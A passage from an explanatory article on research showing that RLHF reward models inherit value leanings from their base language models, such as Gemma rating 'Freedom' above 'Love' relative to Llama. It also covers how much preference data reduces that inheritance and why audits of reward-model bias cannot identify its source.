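They also compared the two language models the way DPO compares a policy with its starting model, using log q − log p as the reward that would turn Gemma into Llama. Here q is a word's probability under Llama and p its probability under Gemma. But this can be large for a word that neither model would ever use. The researchers therefore weighted it by the word's average probability:

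½ · (p + q) · (log q − log p)

A word whose probability rises from one in a billion to one in a million has a log difference of 6.9 but a weighted score of about 0.000003. One that rises from 10% to 50% has a log difference of 1.6 and a weighted score of 0.48. Among all the tokens that Gemma and Llama share, "Freedom" had the highest weighted score and "Love" had the second lowest, above only a formatting symbol. "Freedom" also scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of Gemma and Llama models of various sizes.

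Finished reward models can differ in base model, size and training. To isolate the effect of the base model, Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models from small Gemma and Llama models, using the same comparisons and settings. With about 77,000 comparisons, the gap stopped narrowing about a third of the way through training and never closed. When they trained on different amounts of a second dataset, it took roughly 100,000 comparisons or more to mitigate the gap.

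More data did not always remove the differences between reward models built on different base models. Those built on Alibaba's Qwen still differed from the other two after 100,000 comparisons. There was still a large gap between another team's Gemma and Llama reward models after more than 630,000. That team's training method was designed to preserve the base model's ability to generate text, which may also have preserved its leanings.

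InstructGPT's reward model had 33,207 training prompts with four to nine answers each, which makes about 200,000 to 1.2 million pairs before the researchers discarded ties. That is above the threshold of 100,000, but pairs from one ranking reuse the same few answers, and the threshold comes from only two small models and two kinds of value. The comparison is therefore weak evidence of whether GPT-3's leanings survived in InstructGPT's reward model.

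A plausible explanation for the inheritance is that a reward model learns only about the differences its comparisons contain. If labelers seldom have to choose between an answer that praises freedom and one that praises love, the base model's associations may determine the score. The base model would then have little influence on common matters, such as whether an answer follows an instruction, and more on values that the comparisons rarely cover. Christian and colleagues didn't test this explanation directly. They also worked mostly with one-word answers and didn't train any policies on their reward models, so the size of the effect on a chatbot's ordinary answers is unknown.

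### Why an audit can't identify the source

Their results make every audit harder to interpret. Suppose a reward model scores a secular answer well above a religious one. The labelers' taste, their guesses or the guidelines could have produced the difference. But it could also have come entirely from the base model, if the labelers split evenly or never saw such a pair.

Finding the same leaning in several reward models doesn't show where it came from either. Their developers may have hired similar labelers, written similar guidelines, used the same public preference data, or started from language models trained on similar web text. Ghate and colleagues relate the secular leaning to earlier findings about language models, and attribute those findings to both pretraining data and the sources of annotations. They note that the models they tested had learned from "opaque corpora", so they couldn't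 separate these influences.

If the base model is public, researchers can check whether it already favoured the secular answer before reward training. If it did, the reward model may have inherited that preference, but the labelers may have favoured the same answer. If the comparisons are public too, researchers can count how often labelers chose secular answers and retrain the reward model from another base. To separate the labelers' own preferences from the effect of the guidelines, researchers would still need to give comparable labelers different instructions, an experiment that nobody seems to have run for InstructGPT.

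When a company keeps its reward model private, outsiders can't run even the basic audit. They can test the finished assistant, but its answers also depend on what the policy learned in pretraining, on the other rewards used in training, and on any instructions the company adds to the conversation.
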